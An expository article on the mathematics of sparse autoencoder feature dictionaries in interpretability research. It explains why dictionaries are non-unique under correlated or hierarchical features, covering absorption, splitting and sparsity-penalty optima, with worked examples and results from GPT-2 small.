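# Non-uniqueness of sparse feature dictionaries when features are correlated or hierarchical

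## What is a feature dictionary, and when does it count as unique?

A feature dictionary is a set of directions whose weighted sums approximate the lists of numbers that a neural network computes internally, with only a few directions used in each sum. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, usually learn a dictionary by training a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They hope that each direction stands for a property of the input that a person could name, such as "this text is in French", so that they can use the dictionary to interpret the network. However, different dictionaries can fit the same numbers about equally well, especially when the properties tend to occur together or when one implies another.

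### Features as directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, this list has 512 entries. Many neurons, the individual units of a layer, respond to several unrelated things, so attempts to give each neuron its own meaning have mostly failed.

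Researchers can instead look for meaning in directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, described features of the input as directions in activation space. In this picture, each underlying feature adds its own direction to the activation vector when it is present, and adds more of it when it is present more strongly. The recorded vector is the sum of these contributions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on this linear hypothesis. Adding a single direction to the activations can change a model's behaviour in the expected way, which supports the hypothesis, but researchers have also found representations that are plainly not linear. The survey calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

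A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but a language model seems to represent far more features than it has dimensions. Superposition is the hypothesis that the network does this by using more directions than dimensions and making them only nearly perpendicular. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. He gives a small example of five features in a plane, with directions 72 degrees apart like the points of a pentagon. If two neighbouring features are both on at strength 1, measuring the vector along one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from the neighbour, which stays tolerable as long as few features are on at once. Small trained networks do arrange their features like this. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition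 is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons too.

### Activations as sparse sums

The model behind a feature dictionary is short:

x ≈ Dz

Here x is an activation vector of n numbers. The dictionary D is a table with n rows and m columns, where m is usually much larger than n. Each column is one direction, called an atom. The code z holds m weights, one per atom, and nearly all of them are zero. No weight is negative, because a feature is either absent or present to some degree. The atoms with non-zero weights make up the support of the code.

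Two common measures of a code's size are L0, the number of non-zero weights, and L1, the sum of their absolute values. The code (0, 2, 0, 0.5) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2.5.

When a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, many different codes can reproduce the same x, and requiring few active atoms narrows them down. Sparsity alone is not enough, because with an unlimited supply of atoms, one could place an atom in every possible direction and reconstruct everything with an L0 of 1. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) mentions this limiting case as perfect in theory but completely without structure. The number of atoms, m, therefore also has to be limited, and nobody knows the right m in advance.

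Levine separates two similar problems. In the first, D is known, and if its atoms are spread out well enough, classical results from compressed sensing (the recovery of signals from few measurements) show how to recover a sparse z exactly from x. In the second, called dictionary learning, the researcher has only a trained network's activation vectors and must infer both D and the codes. A dictionary that gives every vector exactly one sparse code is not necessarily unique, because other dictionaries can fit the same vectors and also give each one exactly one sparse code.

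### The sparse autoencoder

Older methods of dictionary learning usually ran a separate search for the code of every data vector, which is too slow for modern language models. An SAE replaces the search with one fixed formula. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were early to try this on language models. The baseline form that Gao and colleagues describe has two steps:

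z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset b from the activation vector, measures the result along m learned directions (the rows of E), adds a learned constant to each measurement, and sets every negative value to zero (the ReLU operation). The second line is the decoder, which adds up the atoms, each weighted by its code value, and then adds b back. Each of the m units between the encoder and decoder is called a latent, and has a code value and an atom. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately use the word "latent" in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* because it still has to be shown whether a latent matches one of the network's own features.

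Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss small on average over a large collection of activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error penalises bad reconstruction, the L1 term penalises large codes, and the researcher chooses λ to set the trade-off between them. L0, the number of nonzero weights, would be a more direct target, but gradient descent gets no signal from it. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and a small change to a weight, such as from 0.5 to 0.4, leaves the count unchanged.

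L1 is an imperfect substitute because it penalizes the size of a code value as well as its being non-zero, so SAEs trained with it produce values that are too small. Rescaling can also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. For example, making every atom ten times longer and every code value ten times smaller cuts the penalty by 90%. SAE training therefore normally fixes each atom's length at 1.

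Gao and colleagues dropped the L1 term. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so L0 never exceeds k and training mainly minimises the squared error. They scaled this up to an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4's activations. They chose the number of latents, so it doesn't measure how many features GPT-4 has.

### Differences that do not matter

Some differences between dictionaries are harmless. Shuffle the atoms, shuffle the code in the same way, and every sum comes out as before. Doubling an atom and halving its code value changes nothing either. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, put both in one line. If P is a matrix that reorders entries and S is one that rescales them, then

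Dz = (D S⁻¹ Pᵀ)(P S z)

and no amount of data could tell the two sides apart. Mathematicians therefore settle for less than literal uniqueness. In *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) a decomposition counts as "essentially unique" when every other one differs from it only by reordering and rescaling. For SAEs even less freedom is left, because atoms of length 1 and non-negative codes rule out rescaling and sign flips, and only the order remains open.

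Hillar and Sommer proved that a dictionary is unique in this sense when no two sparse codes give the same vector and the data contain enough examples of every possible support of a given size. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) showed that fewer supports are enough if, among other conditions, the supports containing any one atom have only that atom in common. Features that co-occur can violate such conditions, and Levine notes that the features of real networks do co-occur.

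### Four kinds of dependence

"Co-occur" covers several situations, and they do different amounts of damage.

The mildest case is loose correlation. Rain and umbrellas appear together more often than they would by chance, but the data also contain rain without umbrellas, umbrellas without rain, and neither. The two separate directions can therefore be found, even if few examples contain one feature without the other.

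Two features co-occur constantly when neither ever appears without the other, as with having a heart and having kidneys among mammals. If their strengths also rise and fall in step, the activation vectors contain only the sum of the two directions and don't determine how to divide it. A dictionary with one merged atom then fits the vectors perfectly.

Nesting is the one-sided version, in which the child feature ("dog") implies the parent ("animal") but the parent also occurs without the child. Every support that contains "dog" then also contains "animal", so these supports share two atoms, where Garfinkle and Hillar allow only one. Their theorem therefore no longer rules out a rival dictionary, though this alone does not prove that one exists. One does exist, known as absorption, in which the dog latent includes the animal direction and the animal latent stays off whenever a dog is present.

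Mutual exclusion means that two features never appear together, just as a day cannot be both Monday and Tuesday. Some supports are then missing from the data, so a theorem that requires all of them does not apply. The weaker condition can still hold. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents coloured shapes, with three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle). The colours are mutually exclusive, and so are the shapes. The supports that contain "blue" are blue circle, blue square and blue triangle, and blue is the only feature they share.

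In their example, if every colour and every shape always appears at the same strength, a dictionary with nine atoms, one for each combination, fits just as well as the dictionary with six. The larger dictionary has an atom for "blue square" but none for "blue". This is consistent with the theorem, which also assumes that code values vary and limits the number of atoms.

### Three questions in one

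A dictionary can be unique in at least three senses, and it is easy to mistake an answer about one for an answer about another.

One question is identifiability, meaning whether the activation vectors, together with stated assumptions about how features produce them, determine a single dictionary up to order and scale. The answer does not depend on any training run. As Shi and colleagues point out, good reconstruction cannot establish that a dictionary is unique. In the coloured shapes example, a dictionary of six atoms and a dictionary of nine both reconstruct everything.

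Uniqueness can also mean that the training objective has one best dictionary. The loss can differ between dictionaries that fit the data equally well. For example, the six-atom dictionary needs two active atoms for each coloured shape and the nine-atom dictionary needs one, so an L0 penalty favours the nine-atom dictionary, even though it has no separate atoms for colours or shapes. A unique best dictionary is therefore not necessarily the correct one. Levine poses the general version as an open problem for mathematicians, asking when every minimiser of the usual squared error plus L1 recovers the true directions under correlated supports, and when it merges co-occurring directions into one.

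The last criterion is whether repeated training runs agree. Each run starts from different random numbers (its seed), so gradient descent can arrive at different dictionaries. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) compares two runs by pairing up their atoms as well as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. One test used artificial data generated from a random dictionary of 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, which with high probability satisfies the classical condition on the atoms. Ordinary TopK SAEs with different seeds still scored only about 0.57 against each other, and 0.48 against the true dictionary. So training can make runs disagree even when the data is not ambiguous. Agreement between runs is weak evidence too, because if the objective favours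 merged atoms, every run may well merge the same ones.

### Why anyone wants a canonical dictionary

Leask and colleagues call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that there is only one such set, it leaves nothing out, and none of its units breaks down into smaller ones. A weaker definition requires only a stated, principled criterion that selects one dictionary from among those that fit.

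With a canonical dictionary, a researcher could list every feature that a network represents at some layer. Such a list may be more valuable for showing which features are absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model represents an intention to deceive, and finds no such latent in an SAE. If another dictionary fits the same activations equally well and does contain one, the auditor has learned very little about the model from the first SAE. Positive findings depend less on the choice of dictionary, since a latent that reliably tracks deception is useful whatever the other latents are. But an "animal" latent that stays off for dogs will still mislead anyone who uses it as a detector. Counts of features and feature-by-feature comparisons of two models also depend on the choice of dictionary.

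Some researchers would stop looking for a unique dictionary, at least for now. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise trying SAEs of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Barez and colleagues recommend presenting an SAE's latents as one valid approximate decomposition among others that may be just as good. This advice is sensible for exploring a model or steering its behaviour. But without a reason to prefer one dictionary, a claim that a feature is absent has to hold for every dictionary that fits.

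## Which dictionaries fit the same activations when one feature implies another?

Suppose a network has one direction, v, for "animal" and another, r, for what distinguishes dogs from other animals, where v and r are perpendicular unit vectors. Ignoring the offset b and all other features, the activation vector is 0 for the 75% of inputs that mention no animal, v for the 20% that mention an animal but no dog, and v + r for the 5% that mention a dog, because a dog is also an animal. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) uses the same frequencies in a toy model and calls a nested pair like this a hierarchy.

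The obvious dictionary has the atoms v and r. If we list the animal latent first, an animal that is not a dog has the code (1, 0) and a dog has the code (1, 1). Many other pairs of atoms reproduce the same activations exactly.

### One dictionary for every δ

Pick a number δ between 0 and 1 and mix that much of the animal direction into the dog atom, which becomes r + δv. Whenever the dog latent is on, it now supplies some of the animal direction too, so the animal latent can fire at 1 − δ instead of 1:

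(1 − δ)v + (r + δv) = v + r

The two δ terms cancel. Inputs without a dog do not use the dog atom, so δ does not affect them. Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ, and more data of the same kind would not help choose between values of δ.

SAE training normally keeps atoms at length 1, but r + δv has length √(1 + δ²). To give it length 1, we divide the atom by √(1 + δ²) and multiply its code value by the same number. A dog then has the code (1 − δ, √(1 + δ²)), whose L1 norm is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²).

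| δ | Code for a dog | L0 for a dog | L1 for a dog | Average L0, all inputs | Average L1, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1.118) | 2 | 1.618 | 0.30 | 0.281 |
| 1 | (0, 1.414) | 1 | 1.414 | 0.25 | 0.271 |

The averages are small because most inputs contribute zero. At δ = 1, for example, the average L1 is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.414 = 0.271. L1 falls steadily as δ grows, while L0 stays the same until δ reaches 1 and then drops.

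The case δ = 1 is absorption. The dog atom points along v + r, and the animal latent is off for every dog. The animal latent still fires on the 20% of inputs that contain other animals, which is four out of five animal inputs. It never fires without an animal, so a researcher who checks just the inputs where it fires will see only animals and may well not notice that dogs are missing.

Chanin and colleagues prove that reconstruction is exact for this whole family and give an encoder that produces the codes. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation vector with v − δr for the animal latent and with r for the dog latent. For a dog, this gives 1 − δ and 1. An SAE's ordinary one-step encoder can therefore compute the codes for any of these dictionaries.

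Their proof leaves the dog atom at its longer length, so their L1 for a dog is 2 − δ, which falls to 1 under full absorption. With atoms of length 1, absorption still lowers L1, but only to 1.414, a saving of 0.586 instead of 1. Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that fixing atom lengths at 1 is equivalent to leaving them free and weighting each code value by its atom's length. This weighting also gives 1.414.

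### How much can the dog latent absorb?

So far every feature has had strength 1. Suppose instead that the animal feature has strength a and the dog feature has strength c, so the vector is av + cr. With the unscaled dog atom r + δv, the dog code is c and the animal code is a − δc. Codes cannot be negative, so δ can be at most a/c. This must hold for every dog in the data, so the largest possible δ is the smallest ratio of parent to child strength among them.

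*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) uses artificial data in which the strength of each active feature is drawn uniformly from between 1 and 2. The smallest parent-to-child ratio is 1/2, with the parent at 1 and the child at 2, so an exact dictionary needs δ ≤ 0.5. At δ = 0.5, the animal latent still fires for practically every dog, but more weakly. If v and r are perpendicular, the average L1 for a dog falls from 3 to about 2.43, while L0 stays at 2. This partial absorption therefore lowers an L1 penalty but not an L0 penalty. Full absorption with perfect reconstruction requires the two strengths to have the same ratio in every dog.

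Inputs that contain the child feature without the parent restrict δ even further. If the network also used r for hot dogs, some vectors would contain r without v. The ratio a/c would be 0 for those vectors, so only δ = 0 would reconstruct all the activations.

However, a few such inputs rule out only an exact fit, so a hierarchy with occasional exceptions is still a problem in practice. The best approximation of a vector r using the atoms v and r + δv misses a fraction δ²/(1 + δ²) of r's squared length, which is 20% at δ = 0.5 and 50% at δ = 1. If one dog input in a hundred were a hot dog, full absorption would add an average squared error of only 0.005 per dog input, which a smaller L1 term can easily offset. Chanin and colleagues saw a weak form of absorption in a toy SAE when the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time.

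### Negative δ

The same trick works in the other direction. Take some number λ ≥ 0, subtract λv from the dog atom, and let the animal latent fire more strongly for dogs:

(1 + λ)v + (r − λv) = v + r

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives this identity for arbitrary strengths, where the animal code goes from a to a + λc. Adding a positive number can't make a code negative, so the ratio of parent to child strength sets no limit here. Both latents still fire on the same inputs. Only the direction of the dog atom and the strength of the animal latent change.

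An L1 penalty discourages larger λ, because the L1 norm of a dog's latent activations is 1 + λ + √(1 + λ²), which rises from 2 at λ = 0 to 3.41 at λ = 1. L0 is the same for every λ, so a method that only limits the number of active latents, like a TopK SAE, does not favor λ = 0. Peng and colleagues also require that no small group of atoms nearly cancels out. This excludes very large λ, because the dog atom would then point almost exactly opposite to the animal atom.

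They conclude that the directions in a hierarchy are not strictly unique, but that the alternatives agree on when each feature is active. The agreement depends on their assumption that the child can be stronger than the parent by any amount, which rules out every positive δ. When all strengths are 1, δ = 1 is allowed and the animal latent stops firing for dogs. Whether their conclusion applies to a given language model therefore depends on how the strengths of its parent and child features vary, which researchers would have to measure.

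Even when dictionaries agree on when each atom fires, their atoms can have different effects when used to steer a model. Adding the dog atom to the model's activation vectors adds only what is specific to dogs at δ = 0. At δ = 1 it also adds "animal", and at negative δ it removes some "animal".

### The same dictionaries as wedges in a plane

We can describe all of these cases by angles in the plane containing v and r. If we measure from v, animals other than dogs lie at 0°, dogs at 45°, and r at 90°. With non-negative codes, two atoms can produce every vector in the wedge between them and no others, so a two-atom dictionary is exact when its wedge contains both 0° and 45°.

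This is a special case of a general rule. In *nonnegative matrix factorization*, where atoms and codes both have no negative entries, exact solutions correspond one-to-one to cones that contain the data (*A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, 2016). SAE atoms may have negative entries, as in semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, where one more atom than the number of dimensions the data span is always enough to fit the data exactly (*Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, 2014). For example, data that point in every direction in a plane need three atoms, because the wedge between two atoms cannot contain all the data.

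In the animal and dog example, every dictionary in the family has one atom at 0°. The other can be at any angle from 45° (δ = 1) through 90° (δ = 0) to just under 180° (δ is negative beyond 90°). Hot dogs at 90° would raise the lower limit to 90°. With Plascencia's strengths, the lower limit is 63.4°, the largest angle that dogs reach.

Moving the first atom below 0° also gives exact dictionaries, but they are less sparse. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and might coin the word "sidewalktree". That person would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", to describe a lone tree. Here the atoms are v + r for "dog" and −r for "not a dog". Each cat needs both, which raises the average L0 from 0.30 to 0.45. Requiring an average L0 of 0.30 or less therefore fixes the animal atom at v but leaves the dog atom free.

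Garfinkle and Hillar's condition on supports also singles out "dog", which fails it. "Animal" passes because the two supports that contain it, animal alone and animal with dog, have only "animal" in common.

Each additional species adds a free number. Cats, for example, have their own direction, their own plane with v, and their own δ, which can differ from the one for dogs. If every animal in the data belonged to a species with its own latent, and each of these latents absorbed v completely, the animal latent would never fire. This would be splitting, where only the specific latents are left.

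### Two features that always occur together

Let h and k be perpendicular unit directions for having a heart and having kidneys. If both features always have strength 1, their sum is h + k, and the merged atom fits it with an L1 norm of 1.414. Any two atoms p and q that add up to h + k also fit it perfectly.

Any vector p works if q = h + k − p, and p doesn't have to lie in the plane of h and k. It could include the direction for French text, provided that q subtracts it. In Pythia-70M, p has 512 components, all of which can be chosen freely. Although two features produced the data, the data determine only the line through h + k.

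If the two strengths vary separately, the vectors spread out over a wedge, which determines the plane of h and k. Any two atoms whose wedge contains all the data still reconstruct it exactly. A researcher could choose the narrowest such wedge, which also gives the smallest L1. This recovers h and k if the data include some vectors that are almost entirely "heart" and others that are almost entirely "kidneys".

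With strengths between 1 and 2, however, the narrowest wedge runs only from 26.6° to 63.4°. Its edges point along 2h + k and h + 2k, so each atom mixes the two features. This wrong dictionary also gives a lower L1, for example 1.49 instead of 2 when both strengths are 1. Peng and colleagues say that features which co-occur exactly are impossible to disentangle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, makes the same point about any unsupervised reconstruction objective, but adds "without additional assumptions". Choosing the narrowest wedge is one such assumption, and it gives the right answer only when the data reach the directions h and k.

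Fixed strengths can cause trouble even when features change partners. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (2018) describes data in which every input uses exactly two of four particular atoms. All six pairs are equally common, and each strength is +1 or −1. A second set of four atoms generates exactly the same data. This is easy to check with four perpendicular unit atoms e₁ to e₄ and these rivals:

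f₁ = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)/2

f₂ = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄)/2

f₃ = (e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − e₄)/2

f₄ = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄)/2

Then f₁ + f₂ equals e₁ + e₂, f₁ − f₂ equals e₃ + e₄, and the other pairs follow the same pattern. With many such blocks of four, the number of indistinguishable dictionaries grows exponentially with the number of active atoms.

The supports meet the conditions of Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, since the pairs that contain e₁ have only e₁ in common. But the theorem also requires many independent examples of each support, and here the strengths take only two values. An SAE could not use these rival dictionaries, because f₁ − f₂ requires a negative code, but the coloured shapes example shows that fixed strengths can also cause non-uniqueness with non-negative codes.

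### A spare atom for the combination

Rain and umbrellas sometimes appear alone, so no other dictionary of two atoms fits them exactly and as sparsely. A third atom changes this. Let h now be the direction for rain and u the direction for umbrellas, perpendicular and with strength 1, and add an atom (h + u)/√2 for the combination. An input with both features then has a whole range of exact codes, in the order rain, umbrella, combination:

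(1 − t, 1 − t, √2·t), for any t from 0 to 1

L1 is 2 − 0.586t, so it falls as the combination latent replaces the two separate ones. L0 is 2 at t = 0, 3 in between, and 1 at t = 1. Suppose that rain alone, umbrellas alone, and both together each make up 10% of inputs. Moving from t = 0 to t = 1 then lowers the average L0 from 0.40 to 0.30 and the average L1 from 0.40 to 0.341. At t = 1, the rain latent is active only for rain without an umbrella. Dorrell argues more generally that whenever a vector activates two different atoms, a spare atom in that vector's direction can fit it equally well with a smaller L1.

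So inputs that contain only one of the features prevent exact absorption when the dictionary has two atoms, but not when it has a spare one. Varying feature strengths don't prevent it either. If rain has strength a and umbrellas have a smaller strength c, the combination latent can cover c of each and the rain latent can cover the remaining a − c. L0 is still 2, but L1 falls from a + c to a − c + 1.414c. For animals and dogs, r never appears alone, so a spare atom along v + r would completely replace the r atom. The r latent would never fire, and the two latents still in use would be those of the absorbed dictionary.

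With a combination atom, one dictionary can also give the same vector several codes. Wang and colleagues quote the classical condition that rules this out. It uses the dictionary's *spark*, the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent (one of them is a weighted sum of the others). Codes with at most s active atoms are unique if the spark is greater than 2s. The three atoms here lie in one plane, so the spark is 3, but the condition requires at least 5 for codes with two active atoms.

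Garfinkle and Hillar allow for learned dictionaries with more atoms than the true one, but each extra atom weakens their guarantee. Suppose the true dictionary has 100 atoms and each belongs to 5 supports. Each extra atom then lowers by 4 the number of true atoms that their theorem guarantees to recover, so a learned dictionary of 110 atoms is guaranteed to contain at least 60 of them. Even this weaker guarantee does not cover nested features.

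### What the equivalent dictionaries share

Every exact dictionary gives the same reconstruction, so any measurement of the reconstructed vector is also the same. For a dog, the measurement along v is 1 at every δ. At δ = 1, the animal latent is off and the dog atom supplies the whole component along v. The reconstruction still contains the information that a dog is an animal, but a researcher who checks only the animal latent would miss it.

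The two atoms also span the same plane for every δ, so the plane can safely be attributed to the network, but the dog atom's exact direction within it cannot. When two features always appear in fixed proportions, the exact dictionaries have less in common. They share only that their atoms can produce the line through h + k.

Dictionaries that fit the same activations sometimes share firing patterns too. The dog latent fires on the same inputs for every δ, including negative values. If all strengths are 1, the animal latent also fires on the same inputs for every δ below 1. With a spare combination atom, both the rain and umbrella latents can change which inputs they fire on, although the plane stays the same. So when two SAEs seem to represent a feature differently, it makes sense to compare the subspaces spanned by small groups of related atoms before comparing individual atoms.

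## Which of the equivalent dictionaries does a sparsity penalty prefer?

Every dictionary in the animal and dog family reconstructs the activations perfectly, so only the sparsity term can separate them. The average L1 penalty falls from 0.300 at δ = 0 to 0.271 at δ = 1, and adding more atoms cannot lower it further. The triangle inequality implies that if unit-length atoms with non-negative weights add up to a vector x, the weights add up to at least the length of x. An animal vector has length 1 and a dog vector has length 1.414, and at δ = 1 each has an atom in its own direction, so the penalty reaches this minimum. The correct dictionary, at δ = 0, has a higher penalty because it represents a dog as v + r, with weights that add up to 2 instead of 1.414.

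Real activations have many more features, and nobody knows the correct dictionary in advance. Dorrell therefore derives properties that any optimal dictionary must have, regardless of how the data were generated. The objective is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁, with atoms of length 1 and non-negative codes. The analysis gives each input its best possible code, which an SAE's one-step encoder cannot always compute, so the results describe an ideal that SAEs only approximate.

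### A condition on optimal dictionaries

A dictionary is not optimal if mixing a little of the other latents' values into one latent's values can lower the loss. The atoms can readjust to keep the reconstruction good. No value may fall below zero, but this restricts such a small change only on inputs where the latent was off.

Working out when no such change exists gives a condition for every latent d. Write θ_dj for the angle between atoms d and j, and m_j for the average value of latent j over all inputs. Then

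(1 − cos θ_d1, 1 − cos θ_d2, …) ∈ conv{ (z₁/m₁, z₂/m₂, …) : inputs with z_d = 0 }

Here "conv" is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the listed points. The left side lists how far each atom points away from atom d, from 0 for the same direction to 2 for the opposite direction. This list must be a weighted average of the codes on inputs where d is off, with each latent measured relative to its own average.

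With two latents, and at least one input on which both are off, this reduces to a single inequality:

1 − cos θ ≤ the largest value of z_j/m_j while d is off

This means latent j must still fire strongly enough when latent d is off. In the rain and umbrella example, each appears alone on 10% of inputs and both appear together on another 10%. The umbrella latent averages 0.2 and reaches 1 without rain, so the ratio is 5. The left side never exceeds 2, so the pair meets the condition at any angle. The same holds with the roles swapped. Correlation alone therefore does not make a two-atom dictionary unstable.

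A nested pair fails the inequality. When the animal latent is off, no dog is present, so the dog latent is off too and the ratio is 0. The inequality then requires cos θ = 1, which means that the two atoms coincide. This rules out every δ below 1, including negative values. At δ = 1, which gives the absorbed dictionary, the animal latent is off for dogs. The dog latent's ratio is therefore 1/0.05 = 20, and the 45° angle requires only 0.29. The ratio in the other direction is 5, so the absorbed dictionary satisfies the inequality in both directions.

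### Splitting and absorption as ways to pass

Mutually exclusive features pass easily. If category j appears on a fraction q_j of inputs and some inputs contain no category, the condition for category k becomes

Σ q_j (1 − cos θ_kj) ≤ 1, summing over all j other than k

For perpendicular atoms, the left side is the combined frequency of the other categories, which is always below 1. For atoms pointing in arbitrary directions, the condition holds when the other categories together cover at most half the inputs. However, if every input belonged to some category, as every date falls on some weekday, perpendicular atoms would fail.

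An optimal dictionary can therefore replace a hierarchy with exclusive categories. Splitting keeps only the specific latents, while absorption also keeps a general latent that activates only for animals without a latent of their own. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one category is "none of the other subcategories".

The condition also applies when full absorption would spoil the reconstruction. With Plascencia's varying strengths, a dictionary that reconstructs exactly can absorb only partly, so the animal and dog latents are still nested and the dictionary cannot be optimal. Turning the dog atom slightly further towards v lowers the penalty for all but a few extreme dogs. For those few, the animal latent switches off and a small error remains. The L1 optimum is therefore slightly inaccurate, and its latents are not nested.

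A companion condition on the reconstruction errors applies when the dictionary has an animal atom but no dog latent. Dorrell shows that the optimal animal atom then includes some of the dog direction, even if the animal and dog directions are perpendicular.

### Checking the condition on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested a published SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. In a sample of about 65,000 tokens from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used to train the SAE, about 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, which gives 14 million ordered pairs. None violated the condition. Including rarer latents raised the count to 77 million pairs, again with no violations. Dorrell also tested 25 latents against groups of up to 100 others at once and found no violations.

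This is a weak test because the inequality uses the largest ratio, so a single token can be enough to pass. For example, suppose a child latent fires on 0.5% of tokens and its atom is perpendicular to its parent's. The pair passes if the child fires once without the parent, at 1/200 of its usual strength. An SAE that is far from optimal could therefore pass if it fires a little noisily.

But the condition can fail. Dorrell ran the same SAE, unchanged, on other text and found violations on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code, but none on English Wikipedia. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French text it is active so widely that an English grammar latent for words like "as" fires only when the foreign-word latent is on. On OpenWebText, the grammar latents involved almost always fire without the foreign-word latent. Applying the SAE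 to other layers of GPT-2 produced 146 violating pairs at layer 4 and 22 at layer 6, but none at layers 7 and 9.

A dictionary that is optimal for one collection of text may not be optimal for another, even for the same network. The optimal dictionary can therefore be called canonical only with respect to a specified collection of text.

### One atom for every ray

When the number of atoms is unlimited, the triangle inequality also implies that each input activates at most one atom at the optimum. As in the rain and umbrellas example, one atom for the combination always incurs a lower penalty than two separate atoms. Two inputs can share an atom only if they lie on the same ray starting at the offset b.

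For small λ, b settles at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. In the animal and dog example, 75% of the vectors are at the origin, so the median is there too. The other vectors lie on two rays, so two atoms are enough. If the coloured shapes have fixed strengths and most inputs contain no shape, there are nine rays, and an L1 penalty would prefer the nine-atom dictionary to the one with three colours and three shapes. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four ever fired, one for each arm.

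This gets much worse if the animal and dog strengths vary independently, because dogs then fill a wedge of the plane and each ratio of the two strengths has its own ray. The optimal dictionary then approaches one atom per data point, except that points within λ of b need none. Such a dictionary would memorise its inputs, and splitting would have no natural stopping point.

Dorrell shows that adding an atom to a dictionary cannot lower the loss if no reconstruction error is longer than λ. At an L1 optimum, the error on each input has a component of exactly λ along every active atom. A vector of length λ can have a component of λ in only one direction. So if any input activates two different atoms, its error must be longer than λ, and adding an atom would lower the loss. This is true of the correct dictionary for rain and umbrellas, because some inputs contain both.

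A limit on the number of active latents, as in a TopK SAE, can leave even a single ray undetermined. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers data along one direction v, with vectors x = av. For positive a, choose any unit vector u perpendicular to v and any angle θ below 90°, and use two atoms:

cos θ · v + sin θ · u and cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Two unit atoms, v cos θ + u sin θ and v cos θ − u sin θ, can reconstruct av exactly when u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. If each atom has the code value a/(2 cos θ), the u parts cancel and the sum is av. Another pair can replace u with a unit vector u′ perpendicular to both v and u. When cos θ = 0.1, both pairs are exact and use two latents, but every atom in the first has a cosine similarity of only 0.01 with every atom in the second. An L1 penalty favors a single atom along v over either pair, because its code is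 a, while each pair's codes sum to 10a. For one-dimensional data like this, Dorrell proves that the L1 optimum needs at most two atoms, which point in opposite directions.

### When does a parent atom replace its children?

A penalty on L0 charges the same amount for every active latent, however strongly it fires. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when such a penalty would make it worthwhile to drop the specific atoms and keep only a general one. Their generator has a parent direction v, say "fruit", and K perpendicular directions r₁, …, r_K for what distinguishes apples, bananas and so on. All have length 1 and each rᵢ is perpendicular to v. A child feature adds v + αrᵢ, where α sets how distinctive the children are. Each child is active independently with probability p, so an input with k active children has the vector

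x = kv + α × (the sum of the k active rᵢ)

The penalised cost is ‖x − x̂‖² + λL0. They compare two ways of coding this vector:

- Child atoms reconstruct it exactly with k active latents, at a cost of λk.
- The parent atom v alone, with code value k, misses all the rᵢ terms, at a cost of α²k + λ.
- The parent is at least as cheap when λ(k − 1) ≥ α²k, so the threshold is λ_c = α²k/(k − 1).

The threshold is 2α² for two active children and about 1.33α² for four. It falls as more children are active because the parent atom saves more latents. With a single active child there is no threshold, because both codes use one latent and the parent's code also has an error.

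Zhang and colleagues call the switch to the parent atom "absorption", but Chanin and colleagues use the word for something different. In Chanin's case the specific latent remains and the general one stays off, whereas in *HiPACE* the parent atom replaces the specific atoms. The child atoms in *HiPACE* already contain v, so a dictionary of child atoms, which Zhang and colleagues count as free of absorption, is close to what Chanin and colleagues would call absorbed or split. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference and state that their theorem does not predict Chanin's kind.

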